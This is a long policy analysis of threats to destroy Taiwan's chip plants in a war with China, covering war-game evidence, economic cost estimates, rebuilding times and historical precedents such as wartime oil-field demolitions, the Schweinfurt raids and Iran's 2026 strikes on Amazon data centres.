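War games are good at revealing choices that planners have overlooked, such as what to do when the missiles run out, but bad at measuring probabilities. Cancian warns against inferring the chance of nuclear use from the CSIS and MIT results. Even if all 15 runs had included conventional strikes on the mainland, the absence of a nuclear response would be consistent with a risk as high as 18% per war, at the 95% confidence level. That calculation also assumes that the players were a fair sample of Chinese leaders, but they were outside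 experts guessing what those leaders would do.

A war game's design can also determine part of its result in advance. CNAS (2024) scripted a Chinese nuclear strike into two later exercises to test how an American team would respond. This is a sensible way to study the response, but it cannot show whether China would launch the strike.

### Why both sides might spare the plants

Attacking a chip plant is arguably less dangerous than attacking many other mainland targets. Geist, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping a U.S.-China Conflict over Taiwan Under the Nuclear Threshold*, call the choice of targets the most influential factor under American control for managing escalation. A strike on leaders or their command systems could make Beijing fear that it was about to lose control of its nuclear weapons and give it a reason to use them quickly. Losing a chip plant would not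 create that fear or that incentive, and the economic harm would build up over months, leaving time to negotiate.

This argument conflicts with the broken nest theory, which relies partly on an economic slump endangering the Communist Party's rule. Fear of losing power also drove teams playing China to use nuclear weapons in the CSIS and MIT war game. A slump would develop much more slowly than a defeat on the beaches, so the risk of nuclear use is probably smaller. But if China lost both the battle and its chip industry, its leaders would have less to preserve by accepting a ceasefire.

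Both sides might also spare each other's plants out of self-interest. The Hoover Institution sees no inherent reason why two nuclear powers could not keep a war conventional if both were determined to, and they could observe a narrower limit on industrial targets in the same way. Suppose that destroying the enemy's plants is worth B to a government, and losing its own would cost it H. Let a be the chance that it loses its own plants if it attacks, and b the chance that it loses them even if it holds back. Restraint pays when

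(a − b) × H > B

If H is 30, B is 10, a is 70% and b is 20%, attacking raises the government's expected losses by 15 and gains it only 10, so it should hold back. If it comes to think it has a 50% chance of losing its plants even if it holds back, attacking raises its expected losses by only 6, so it should strike. Restraint therefore depends on each side believing the other will hold back. That belief would be hard to maintain after a few stray missiles, or after a spiral like those RAND found in several games, in which each side thought it was responding in kind but the other saw an escalation.

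The United States and China both have plants to protect, and the factories in Arizona give Washington more to lose each year. If Taiwan destroyed its own plants, it would have no chip industry left for China to threaten and much less reason to spare the mainland's. Washington could try to restrain Taiwan by making its help conditional on sparing mainland plants, but a public promise to leave them alone would remove one of the punishments that McKinney and Harris wanted Beijing to fear.

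## What the loss of the factories would cost, and to whom

Michèle Flournoy, the former Pentagon official who called destroying TSMC a terrible idea, said it would cost the world economy two trillion dollars in the first year. McKinney finds this a strange objection, because an invasion would already have done massive damage to Taiwan and disrupted the world economy. Settling the argument requires knowing how much destroying the plants would add to the cost of a war, but almost all the published estimates are for a war or blockade as a whole.

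### What the estimates count

Flournoy's figure resembles an estimate in Rhodium Group's *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict* (December 2022), which adds up the business that a blockade stopping all of Taiwan's trade would put at risk over a year. Companies that use Taiwanese chips could lose up to $1.6 trillion in sales. Another $565 billion of trade with Taiwan would be at risk, as would more than $270 billion of China's trade, because banks would stop financing it. The chip users' lost sales make up about two thirds of the total. The US State Department shared a $2.5 trillion estimate by Rhodium with allied governments, according to investingLive's *US says conflict & a Chinese blockade of Taiwan trade would spark…* (2022). If Flournoy's figure came from this work, it describes a blockade that leaves the plants intact, which supports McKinney's case more than hers.

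Rhodium says it did not estimate lost GDP, but Bloomberg's economists did. In January 2024 they put the cost of a blockade at $5 trillion and of a war at $10 trillion, figures that MUFG's *Elevated Geopolitical Risk in the Taiwan Strait* (2024) reproduces. In a February 2026 update, Bloomberg Economics (2026) raised its estimate of the first-year cost of a war between the United States and China to $10.6 trillion, or 9.6% of world GDP. It put the cost of a year-long blockade at 5.3% of world GDP, which would be about $5.9 trillion.

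Bloomberg counts losses from chip shortages, disrupted trade and financial panic. Without Taiwan, the world would lose 62% of its capacity to make cutting-edge logic chips (the kind that do calculations) and 31% of its capacity to make less advanced ones. Bloomberg assumes that industries that use chips would cut their output in proportion. In Bloomberg's war scenario, China also stops exporting its own chips, trade between the United States and China ends, and fighting disrupts ports across East Asia. If an industry is hit by both a chip shortage and lost trade, Bloomberg counts only the larger shock.

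The clearest breakdown is for South Korea, whose GDP falls by 23% in the war. Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%* attributes 15.5 percentage points of that fall to semiconductors, 6 to trade and 1.5 to finance. Chips again account for about two thirds of the loss, though some of the missing chips are Chinese.

Other estimates cover only the loss of Taiwan's chips. BCG and SIA's *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (2021), by a consulting firm and the American chip industry's association, calculates that a one-year stoppage would cost Taiwan's foundries $42 billion in revenue and the makers of electronic devices $490 billion. According to Mickle's *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*, the association then commissioned a confidential study from McKinsey, which found that losing Taiwan's chips would cut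 American output by 11%, or $2.5 trillion, and China's by 16%, or $2.8 trillion.

Avril Haines, then the US director of national intelligence, told senators in May 2023 that an invasion that stopped TSMC's production would cost the world between $600 billion and $1 trillion a year for the first few years, the Taipei Times reported. She called this a "general estimate", according to Reuters' *Top US spy says Chinese invasion halting Taiwan chip production would be…*. The Institute for Economics and Peace, on its website Vision of Humanity, puts the first-year cost of a blockade at $2.7 trillion.

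| Estimate | Scenario | Measure | Result | Part due to chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCG and SIA, 2021 | Taiwan's foundries stop for a year | Device makers' revenue | $490 billion | All |
| Rhodium Group, 2022 | Blockade, at a yearly rate | Business at risk | Over $2 trillion | About two thirds |
| McKinsey, 2022 | Loss of Taiwan's chips | GDP of the US and China | $5.3 trillion for the two | All |
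| Haines, 2023 | TSMC stops | "Financial impact" per year | $0.6–1 trillion | All |
| Vision of Humanity | Blockade, first year | World output | $2.7 trillion (2.8%) | Not separated |
| Bloomberg Economics, 2026 | Blockade for a year | World GDP | 5.3% | Most |
| Bloomberg Economics, 2026 | US–China war, first year | World GDP | $10.6 trillion (9.6%) | About two thirds in South Korea |

### Why the estimates disagree

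Some of these numbers measure revenue and others GDP. Lost revenue can't be compared directly with a fall in GDP, because adding up companies' revenue counts the same chip more than once, first when TSMC sells it and again in the price of the phone that contains it.

The larger disagreement is about how well manufacturers would cope. Haines estimates a loss of about 0.5% to 1% of world output, while Bloomberg's figure for a blockade is more than five times as high. Bloomberg treats a chip as a "golden screw", a part without which production stops. It estimates that world GDP would fall by more than 15% if every industry that depends on chips shut down completely in a war. Experience suggests that firms adapt to some degree. During the chip shortage of 2021, according to Rhodium Group, car production fell by around 13% in Europe and nearly 20% in Germany. Those are large losses from a much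 milder shortage, in which carmakers could still get most of their chips. Nobody knows how they would manage without Taiwan's.

The older estimates are also out of date. Judging by TrendForce's figures, TSMC took in about $39 billion in the second quarter of 2026, nearly as much as BCG and SIA expected all of Taiwan's foundries to lose in a year. World chip sales were forecast to grow from about $770 billion in 2025 to $975 billion in 2026, according to the Indian think tank ORF. Much of that growth comes from expensive AI chips, so the potential losses to makers of cars and phones may not have grown as fast.

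Estimates that leave out chips are far lower. Veetil and Vemmarath (2026), in *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions*, model the closure of the main sea passages in East Asia, including the waters between Taiwan and the Philippines. The closures cost the world only about 0.4% of GDP, because ships can take other routes and Taiwan's chips leave by air. Closing the Strait of Hormuz costs 2.8% in the same model. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) instead ranks a Taiwan crisis above a Hormuz one. Both rankings can be right, because a Taiwan crisis would cost more mainly if it cut off the supply of chips.

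None of the totals covers everything. Rhodium left out sanctions on China. Rhodium and the Atlantic Council later estimated that sanctions would put $3 trillion at stake, according to Magnier in the South China Morning Post. Bloomberg left out China's likely ban on exporting critical minerals and assumed that nobody used nuclear weapons. But it also counted a full year of war for simplicity, although it thinks a few months is plausible.

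### How long it would take to replace the plants

A chip factory typically takes two to four years to build and bring into production, and needs 3,000 to 6,000 workers, most of them skilled technicians. In 2021 BCG and SIA estimated that replacing Taiwan's foundries elsewhere would take at least three years and $350 billion.

That figure is probably too low now. Mickle reports that the United States is on course to spend $200 billion on chip plants through 2030, which would raise its capacity by half but leave it with about 10% of world production. That increase is half of a tenth, or 5%, of the world's capacity. If Taiwan has about a fifth, as Vision of Humanity says it recently did, replacing it at American prices would cost roughly $800 billion. Plants in Asia would be cheaper, so $500 billion is a reasonable middle figure.

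Shortages of equipment and skilled workers might limit rebuilding more than money would. Several governments would be ordering the same machines at once, and ASML would have to train more engineers to maintain them. The new plants would also need people who know how to run leading-edge production, most of whom live in Taiwan. If the evacuation McKinney and Harris proposed had failed, rebuilding could take much longer than three years.

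Undamaged plants recover much faster. BCG and SIA report that an earthquake in 1999 stopped Taiwanese chip plants for six days, and that the 2011 earthquake and tsunami closed several Japanese fabs for several months. Bloomberg says that fabs left idle by a blockade could take months to resume exports.

In late 2026, factories elsewhere could replace only a small part of Taiwan's best chips, since TSMC still had most of its capacity on the island. Samsung and Intel have their own plants, but their technology had fallen behind TSMC's, and both had struggled to find customers for new American factories. Tesla has since ordered chips from Samsung's plant in Texas, and Apple has been evaluating Intel's manufacturing. Engineers would also have to rework a chip designed for TSMC's process before another company could make it.

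Some products would fare better than others. Intel has more than 70% of the market for PC processors, so Bloomberg expects the PC industry to lose 30% to 40% of its revenue, while smartphone sales could fall by as much as 80%. Battery-electric cars rely heavily on older chips that other countries can supply more easily. A 2024 forecast by SIA and BCG put the US share of the world's advanced logic capacity at 28% by 2032, up from none in 2022, according to Converge Digest. That capacity would make the loss of Taiwan's factories much less damaging, but it would not do so in a war during the next few years.

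### What destruction adds to the cost of a war

Bloomberg's war scenario already assumes that the world loses all of Taiwan's chips for a year, so destroying the plants would add almost nothing to the scenario's $10.6 trillion cost. McKinney is therefore right about the first year, the period Flournoy spoke about. The extra cost would come later, and only if the plants would otherwise have resumed production.

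In a German Marshall Fund analysis (2026), Logan Wright and Charlie Vest compare a brief quarantine of Taiwan to a typhoon. Businesses would draw on chip stocks that could last several weeks, and the cost to the rest of the world would probably be low. The McKinsey study found that many of the biggest American technology companies could operate for several months on their stocks. If Taiwan destroyed its plants at the start of such a crisis, a manageable shortage would become a lasting one.

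In a long occupation, the plants might never supply the outside world again. Foreign suppliers could leave and the newest lines stop, or China could keep the output for itself. Customers in America and Europe would then lose just as much as if the plants had been destroyed.

Suppose that losing Taiwan's chips costs the world $1 trillion a year, the top of Haines's range, and that new plants elsewhere produce nothing for two years and then close a quarter of the gap each year. The losses are $1 trillion in each of the first two years, then $0.75 trillion, $0.5 trillion and $0.25 trillion, for a five-year total of $3.5 trillion. Building the new plants costs another $0.5 trillion, one-seventh of that loss.

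| What happens to the plants | Cost to the world, $ trillion | Extra cost if someone had destroyed them |
|---|---|---|
| Four-month blockade, then four months at half output | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| One-year war that Taiwan survives, then a year at half output | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Occupation, with the plants idle for good | 4.0 | None |
| Destruction | 4.0 | – |

Nobody knows before a war which row will apply. In the earlier broken nest example, Taiwan held out in 40% of invasions. If its plants would have survived the fighting in half of those, there is a 20% chance that destroying them eliminates plants the world would have got back. The expected extra cost is 20% of $2.5 trillion, or $0.5 trillion. If there is another 20% chance that the plants would have resumed exports under Chinese control, the expected extra cost doubles to $1 trillion. McKinney would reject that addition because he doesn't think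 the West should buy chips from an occupied Taiwan.

By this measure, destroying the factories would add far less to the cost of an invasion than Flournoy's two trillion dollars. Including the later loss of chips, a war in this example costs the world about $13.1 trillion without deliberate destruction and $13.6 trillion with it. If the chance of war over a decade is 10%, the threat would be worth making on financial grounds alone if it lowered that chance to about 9.6%.

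The risk of an accident makes the threat harder to justify. An automatic trigger that went off by mistake in peacetime would cost the world the full $4 trillion. If the chance of such an accident is 5% over the decade, as assumed earlier, the threat has to lower the chance of war from 10% to about 8.2% to be justified.

Bloomberg's high estimate for a blockade suggests that chips may be worth much more than $1 trillion a year. At $4 trillion a year, the expected extra cost of destruction rises from $0.5 trillion to $1.7 trillion, and the threat has to lower the chance of war to about 5.8%. An accident also costs more when the plants are more valuable to the world, which strengthens the case for a shutdown that engineers could reverse.

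### Who would bear the losses

| Economy | Fall in GDP, year-long blockade | Fall in GDP, first year of war |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 12.5% | 40% |
| China | 8.9% | 11% |
| United States | 3.2% | 6.6% |
| South Korea | – | 23% |
| Japan | – | 14.7% |
| European Union | – | 10.9% |
| India | – | 8% |

These are all Bloomberg's figures. The 40% figure for Taiwan is an assumption based on other modern wars, not a result of the model. The 12.5% figure for a blockade looks too low, because the chip sector is roughly 20% of Taiwan's GDP, according to Haver Analytics, and a year without exports or imported materials would stop most of it. Vision of Humanity expects a blockade to shrink Taiwan's economy by nearly 40%.

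China would lose more than the United States as a share of its economy, because it assembles so much of the world's electronics. Walters points out that most of the Taiwanese chips that reach America arrive inside products assembled in China and other parts of Asia. The gap would narrow in a war, partly because China would keep its own older chips at home. Bloomberg expects Chinese manufacturing to face a 30% shortfall in chips, while production in industries elsewhere that use chips falls by 65% to 75%.

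America's allies have at least as much to lose as China. In Bloomberg's war scenario, GDP falls further in South Korea and Japan than in China, and about as far in the European Union. Their governments would have good reason to object if Taipei or Washington planned to destroy the plants without consulting them.

Poorer countries would suffer mostly through their economic ties to China. Rhodium expects Chinese demand for raw materials to drop, which would hurt countries that export them and might push some into default. Sri Lanka, Pakistan and Laos have relied on China to renew or refinance their loans, and China would probably stop lending in a crisis. Vietnam would lose supplies as well as customers, since Chinese parts make up over 14% of the value of its exports. The Duke Center for International Development says a blockade could also cause economic turmoil in the Democratic Republic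 of Congo, Chile, Nicaragua and Zimbabwe. Most of this harm would come from the war or blockade itself, but destroying the factories would prolong shortages of goods such as medical devices and farm machinery, and poor countries would be least able to afford the higher prices.

### What would happen to AI development

For AI developers, the first year would be much the same whether the plants were idle or destroyed. Nearly all existing AI chips would still be running after a year without new ones, and if the plants then restarted, developers would have lost a year or two of growth. If the plants were destroyed, the earlier estimate implies that almost half of today's computing power would wear out within four years, while replacement plants were still starting up.

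Developers could order chips made with older processes, which more factories can supply. Yadav and Reason estimated in 2023 that training a leading model on such chips could cost up to 20 times as much in total. A government that considered AI vital might pay that, but few companies could, and those companies would be competing with phone and car makers for the same factories.

Companies building data centres might also run short of money. TSMC's ten biggest customers had a combined market value of $14 trillion in February 2026, and Bloomberg warns that its model may understate the market crash that would follow if TSMC's plants stopped. Investors who had lost a large part of that value would be slow to pay for new data centres. This would hurt Western companies more than Chinese ones, since they use far more of TSMC's chips.

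### Would destruction punish its authors as much as China?

Who would bear the extra cost of destroying Taiwan's chip factories depends on who wins the war. McKinsey's figures for losing Taiwan's chips, $2.5 trillion for the United States and $2.8 trillion for China, measure the cost of the factories stopping, which a war would probably cause even if they were not destroyed. The figures therefore don't show that destruction would hurt both sides about equally, though they may seem to. That claim also understates the harm to Taiwan, which would lose its main industry.

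If China conquers Taiwan and the embargo on the plants holds, destroying them costs America and its allies very little. China loses whatever it could have gained from running or studying them, and Taiwanese workers lose jobs they might have kept under occupation. If Taiwan survives, nearly all the extra cost falls on Taiwan and its customers. China would also suffer if it could have gone back to buying Taiwanese chips, but after an attempted invasion Taiwan would supply its other customers first.

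Destroying the factories early would therefore hurt Taiwan most if it went on to win the war. Taiwan could avoid this by waiting until it was clearly losing, but the earlier example showed that a threat to destroy them late deters less.

Even if losing the factories would hurt China badly, the threat of that loss may not change its decision to invade. Wright and Vest expect economic costs to restrain Beijing in a minor clash, where it has limited aims and needs to keep its export markets open. They doubt that costs alone would stop a government that had already decided on a major war, which is what the threat is meant to deter.

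Taiwan's losses could also last longer than other countries'. Vision of Humanity suggests that the United States, the European Union, South Korea and Japan might eventually emerge stronger, because the loss of Taiwan's plants would speed up their own chip programmes. Customers who moved to those new plants would have little reason to return to Taiwan. Yadav and Reason cite Japan, whose chip industry has struggled to recover since its decline in the 1990s. They add that the United States would have less reason to fight to free Taiwan if the island had lost its industry.

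Taiwan's allies could take on some of this risk by promising to pay for new plants on the island if Taiwan survived. This might cost them hundreds of billions of dollars, but Taiwan's leaders would have less to lose by carrying out the threat to destroy the factories, so Beijing would have more reason to believe it.

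## What past attacks on industry and data centres achieved

Nobody has destroyed a leading-edge chip plant in a war, so the evidence must come from other industries. Governments have threatened to wreck their own mines to keep an invader out, burned their own oil fields so that a conqueror could not use them, and bombed an enemy's factories in the hope of stopping its armies. In March 2026 Iran struck Amazon's data centres in the Persian Gulf, which provides a case from computing.

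### Sweden's iron ore

McKinney and Harris cite one precedent for the broken nest, Sweden's threat during the Second World War to destroy its iron ore mines if Germany invaded. They rely on a 1960 article by Gunnar Hägglöf, a Swedish diplomat who had negotiated wartime trade agreements and so was partly describing his own work.

Germany badly wanted Sweden's iron ore. The war had cut off nearly all its other foreign suppliers, and ore from Swedish Lapland was about 60% iron, so German steelmakers needed fewer workers, less furnace capacity and about 2 million tons less coal a year than they would have with domestic ore. Yet Germany did not invade Sweden when it occupied Denmark and Norway in April 1940, or at any time afterwards.

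The threat may have helped, but Germany had other reasons to hold back. The most important is that Sweden kept selling it the ore, and an invasion would have disrupted that supply. Until 1943, Sweden also let German soldiers cross the country by train, and they made about two million journeys. Germany captured the iron mines of Lorraine in 1940, which made Swedish ore less vital, and from 1941 it needed its troops in the Soviet Union.

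McKinney and Harris cite no German record showing that Hitler wanted to invade Sweden and dropped the idea because of the mines. Such a record would make the precedent much stronger. Hitler also kept a long-term plan to occupy Sweden. Swedish leaders do not seem to have felt safe either. Historians have often criticised them for staying too cautious after the German danger had receded, though *Justifiable caution* (Gilmour, 2025) disputes this. Either way, a government that trusted its threat would have had less need for caution. Sweden also planned to destroy its ball-bearing plants, but never announced this as a deterrent.

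Sweden was an easy case for this kind of threat. Germany wanted the ore more than it wanted the country, so V (the political value of the target) was low. G (the gain from capturing the industry) was also low, because Germany could buy the ore. China wants Taiwan for political reasons and cannot freely buy the best chips. If anything, Sweden's experience supports the silicon shield more than the broken nest, because the mines protected Sweden while it kept supplying Germany.

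Britain's interest in cutting off Germany's supply of Swedish iron ore gave Germany a reason to invade Norway first. According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, British trade envoys warned the Swedes in April 1939 that Britain might have to destroy the iron mines in a war. Britain later considered occupying them, under cover of helping Finland against the Soviet Union, and laid sea mines in Norwegian waters to stop the ore ships. Hitler's order to invade Norway listed protecting the ore supply as one of its aims. He also wanted naval bases, so Britain's actions were not the only cause. An American threat to TSMC would similarly give China a reason to move first if Chinese leaders thought they could capture the plants in time.

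### Oil fields that a conqueror captured

Romania joined the Allies in August 1916, and by December German-led armies had taken Bucharest and the main oil region. Britain had sent John Norton-Griffiths, an engineer and member of parliament, to destroy the oil industry before those armies arrived. Romanian officials held back until the front was collapsing, and Norton-Griffiths and his helpers then wrecked about 70 refineries and burned some 800,000 tonnes of oil.

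Dutch engineers did much the same in early 1942, as Japanese forces invaded the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia.

| Oil fields | Output before | First year under the conqueror | Second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romania | 1.8 million tonnes (1914) | 0.5 million (1917) | 1.2 million (1918) |
| Dutch East Indies and nearby fields | 65 million barrels (1940) | 26 million (1942) | 50 million (1943) |

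In each case the conquerors lost most of a year's output, and by the second year they had restored production to between two thirds and three quarters of its earlier level. The Germans needed about five months to restart production in Romania, according to Daniel Yergin's history of the oil industry, *The Prize*. The delay helped the Allies. Erich Ludendorff, who directed Germany's war effort, later blamed part of the country's oil shortage on Norton-Griffiths. But Germany still got a good deal of Romanian oil for its last offensives in 1918.

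The prospect of demolition did not deter Japan from seizing the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies. Japan's planners expected the Dutch to wreck the fields and assumed that only about 2 million barrels would reach Japan in the first year. They chose war anyway, because the American embargo had left them with shrinking reserves and they thought two or three years of rebuilding was bearable. More than 10 million barrels arrived in 1942, after Japan sent most of its own oil workers south to repair the damage.

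The Japanese also tried to prevent the demolitions. They dropped paratroopers at Palembang, on Sumatra, and captured one of the two large refineries there mostly intact. At Balikpapan, on Borneo, they threatened to kill the Dutch if anyone destroyed the oil installations. The Dutch destroyed them, and Japanese troops later murdered about 80 people in reprisal. A Taiwanese engineer ordered to disable a fab might face a similar threat, which gives Beijing another reason to doubt that the engineer would obey.

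Allied submarines and aircraft eventually denied Japan more oil than the Dutch did. In 1944 the captured fields still produced 37 million barrels, but only about 5 million reached Japan because the Allies had sunk so many tankers. The closest equivalent for chips is the embargo on parts and service that David Sacks prefers to bombing. Sinking tankers and withholding parts and service both leave the conqueror in control of the industry but cut off the transport or supplies it depends on, and both take years of effort.

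### Britain's attack on the French fleet

Robert O'Brien compared destroying TSMC to Britain's attack on the French navy in July 1940. France had just signed an armistice that left its ships in French hands, disarmed under German and Italian supervision. French leaders promised never to let Germany have them, but Winston Churchill's government did not want to rely on that promise. At Mers-el-Kébir in Algeria, a British force told the French admiral to join Britain, sail out of Germany's reach or sink his own ships. When he refused, the British opened fire and killed nearly 1,300 French sailors.

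The attack only partly succeeded. It sank one battleship and damaged two others, but a fourth escaped to Toulon, in southern France. The French later patched up the damaged ships and sent them there too. When German troops tried to seize the fleet at Toulon in November 1942, French crews sank more than 70 vessels, including the three battleships that had survived the British attack.

France therefore kept its promise, and Britain had killed its former allies to prevent a German capture of the fleet that the French later prevented themselves. Churchill could not have known this in 1940, just as an American president could not know whether Taiwanese engineers would disable the fabs. But Britain might have lost control of the sea if Churchill had wrongly trusted the French, while a wrong guess about TSMC would have much slower effects, because captured fabs would not help China win the battle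 already under way.

In response to the attack, France's government broke off relations with Britain, and French troops fought British forces at Dakar later that year and in Syria in 1941. The attack also helped persuade President Roosevelt that Britain would fight on, which gives some support to Colby's argument about showing resolve. But France had already left the war, whereas Taiwan would still be America's partner, and perhaps still fighting, when the United States struck.

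### Bombing ball bearings and fuel

American planners targeted German ball bearings in 1943 for much the same reason that people now worry about TSMC. Almost every machine needed bearings, and about half of Germany's output came from around one town, Schweinfurt.

The US Strategic Bombing Survey, an official study begun in 1944, found that the first big raid, in August 1943, cut Schweinfurt's bearing output to 35% of its earlier level by September. A second raid in October again did severe damage, but German fighters and guns brought down about 60 bombers, and the Americans did not return for four months. Germany used that time to spread production among other sites, redesign equipment to use other types of bearings and draw on its stocks. The bombs had also done much more damage to buildings than to machine tools. By the autumn of 1944 output was back to its old level, and the survey found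 no measurable effect on essential war production.

Albert Speer, Germany's armaments minister, wrote after the war that continued raids would have brought arms production to a standstill within four months. Nobody can test that claim, and his recollections were often self-serving. But the survey's finding doesn't refute him, because it concerns intermittent raids.

By contrast, attacks on the German plants that made synthetic fuel from coal cut output sharply. The survey reports that the plants were producing an average of 316,000 tons a month when systematic attacks began in May 1944. Output fell to 107,000 tons in June and 17,000 in September. Synthetic aviation fuel fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September, which left the German air force barely able to fly its aircraft or train pilots.

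The attacks on fuel plants achieved more than those on bearing factories partly because the Allies kept them up. They attacked the largest plant, at Leuna, 22 times, and over the following year its output averaged 9% of capacity. Germany put as many as 350,000 people to work repairing and dispersing its bombed factories, but the bombers kept returning. By then the Americans also had fighters that could escort the bombers all the way. Fuel was harder to do without than bearings, because a tank can run for months on the bearings it has but burns fuel every day, and Germany had no good substitute for petrol.

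Later historians have corrected the survey's account. Adam Tooze's *The Wages of Destruction* (2006) argues that the survey underrated earlier bombing, because British attacks on the Ruhr in 1943 stopped the growth of German arms output for months. Alfred Mierzejewski's *The Collapse of the German War Economy* (1988) attributes the final collapse mainly to attacks on railways and canals, which kept coal from reaching factories. The Soviet army's capture of Romania's oil fields in August 1944 also contributed to the fuel shortage. These findings do not show that the ball-bearing raids succeeded, but they make fuel a weaker example of a single target whose loss ruins an economy.

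### Ukraine's strikes on Russian refineries

Ukraine has been attacking Russian refineries with long-range drones since early 2024. In October 2025 the International Energy Agency estimated that the attacks had cut Russian refining by about 500,000 barrels a day, or roughly a tenth. Some regions ran short of petrol, and the government restricted fuel exports.

The damage was limited because Russia had more refining capacity than it needed, could export crude oil it couldn't refine, and could often repair a plant within weeks. Ukraine therefore had to keep hitting the same refineries, as the Allies did with German fuel plants. Sanctions made some repairs harder, since many refineries use Western equipment, but Russia could still make petrol.

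Ukraine was still attacking Russian oil facilities in July 2026, when Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* described a strategy that seemed designed to harm Russia beyond the battlefield. More than two years of strikes had increased the harm the war did to Russia. They may also have made its army's logistics more difficult, and this effect might grow as repairs pile up. But attacks on this scale have not persuaded the Russian government, which regards the war as vital, to stop fighting.

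### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. The next day, Iranian drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the world's leading cloud computing provider. Another drone landed near an AWS data centre in Bahrain and damaged it. Several accounts say the strikes happened before dawn, but 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reports that AWS timed the first hit at 4:30 a.m. Pacific time, which was 4:30 p.m. in Dubai.

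*Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), calls this the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centres. It is less clear that the damage in Bahrain was intended.

#### What failed, and for how long

AWS divides each region into separate zones so that the others can take over if one fails. The strikes in the UAE disabled two of the three zones at once, and *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that this defeated the usual backup plans. At its worst, the outage affected 109 AWS services in the UAE and fully disrupted 25 of them, according to Cyber Security News. The ride-hailing and delivery app Careem and the payment companies Alaan and Hubpay had outages. Several large banks also had outages, but *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and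 Bahrain, disrupting services* (The National, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether these were connected to AWS.

The disruption stayed within the region. Kelvin Chan of the Associated Press, in *Iran's revenge* (2026), contrasted it with earlier AWS software failures that caused outages worldwide.

AWS first estimated that restoring power and connectivity would take at least a day, though it warned that recovery would be prolonged. The UAE sites were still disrupted on 11 March. Bahrain was disrupted again later that month, and in April a second zone there failed and took the whole region offline. On 15 September AWS said that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or in one of the UAE zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). It was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised its next update on Bahrain in early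 2027.

Most customers had moved elsewhere long before that, by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach. The main exceptions were banks, hospitals and government agencies that national rules required to keep data inside the country. Christian writes that they had to put up with the outage.

The Iran strikes on AWS data centres barely hurt Amazon's business. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that AWS took in $42.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, a record pace, and that Amazon planned to spend $220 billion that year, mostly on new infrastructure. Amazon could lose a whole region and keep growing because it had many others.

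#### Why Iran did it

Iran's explanations changed as the war went on. The Fars news agency said Iran had targeted the Bahrain site to identify its role in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. On 31 March the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the force that carried out the strikes, threatened 18 companies, including Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, which it accused of supplying targeting data for assassinations of Iranians. bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026) describes the attacks the IRGC claimed two days later as a follow-up to that threat. In July the IRGC said it had hit Amazon in Bahrain again, this time in retaliation for an American strike on an unfinished nuclear power plant.

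Not all of Iran's claims to have hit data centres are reliable. Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire at a company's facility after the April attack, but the UAE government denied that Iran had hit Oracle's data centre in Dubai. *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (Kamiar, 2026) found no confirmation of the July strike from Amazon, Bahrain or the United States. If the site was already offline and beyond recovery, another strike would have achieved little.

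Joseph Jarnecki and Noah Sylvia, in RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, suggest that Iran wanted to scare investors away from the Gulf states, find out what the data centres did for its enemies and make ordinary people feel the war. They think it very unlikely that Iran knew whether the American or Israeli armed forces used these sites. Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers* offers a simpler explanation, that Iran may have hit the data centres because it could. Iran fired thousands of missiles and drones at the UAE and Bahrain, some of which also hit airports and hotels.

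#### The military effect

No public evidence shows that the strikes hurt any country's armed forces. The American military uses AWS, and *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) cites reports that it ran Anthropic's AI model Claude on AWS for intelligence work during the war. But American rules normally require cloud companies to keep military data in the United States or on Defense Department premises, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. A military customer could also have moved its work to another region, as the commercial customers did. Secrecy would hide some kinds of damage, however, so the strikes may have done military harm that is not publicly known.

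The strikes did not stop the attacks on Iran either. A missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit a data centre of Iran's state-run Bank Sepah on 11 March. An interim ceasefire later collapsed, and by July the United States was bombing Iranian bridges, railways and energy sites. The IRGC had made a specific threat against American companies and carried out at least part of it, so the threat was credible. It still failed because the harm was small compared with what Washington and Israel wanted from the war.

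The strikes may have a longer-lasting effect on where companies build. President Trump's tour of the Gulf in May 2025 produced more than $2 trillion in investment pledges, including one for a campus in Abu Dhabi that would be the largest AI facility outside the United States. Cheap energy and plentiful money still attract developers, who now also have to consider air defence. By September the UAE was considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. UNIDIR warns that a war could also spread to neutral countries if a government wanted to destroy its enemy's computing power wherever it was.

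These strikes are weak evidence about what would happen if China or the United States hit the other's data centres under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Iran attacked countries without nuclear weapons, in the middle of a war, and apparently wasn't trying to stop a particular AI project. The strikes do show that a government will attack commercial data centres without knowing what runs on them, which is the mistake that critics of the theory fear.

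### How chip plants differ

Chip plants are much harder to replace than anything in these cases, because replacing a leading-edge fab takes years and few companies know how to run one. AWS's customers could copy their work to another country within days or weeks. The Romanians and the Dutch burned their refineries, but the oil was still in the ground. Germany could dig the tools out of its damaged bearing factories and use them in other buildings.

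These cases can be compared by their total lost production. Based on the table, Romania's oil fields lost about one year of normal output in the two years after the demolition, and those in and around the Indies lost about ten months. In the earlier example estimating the cost of destroying Taiwan's plants, the world would lose three and a half years of their output over five years.

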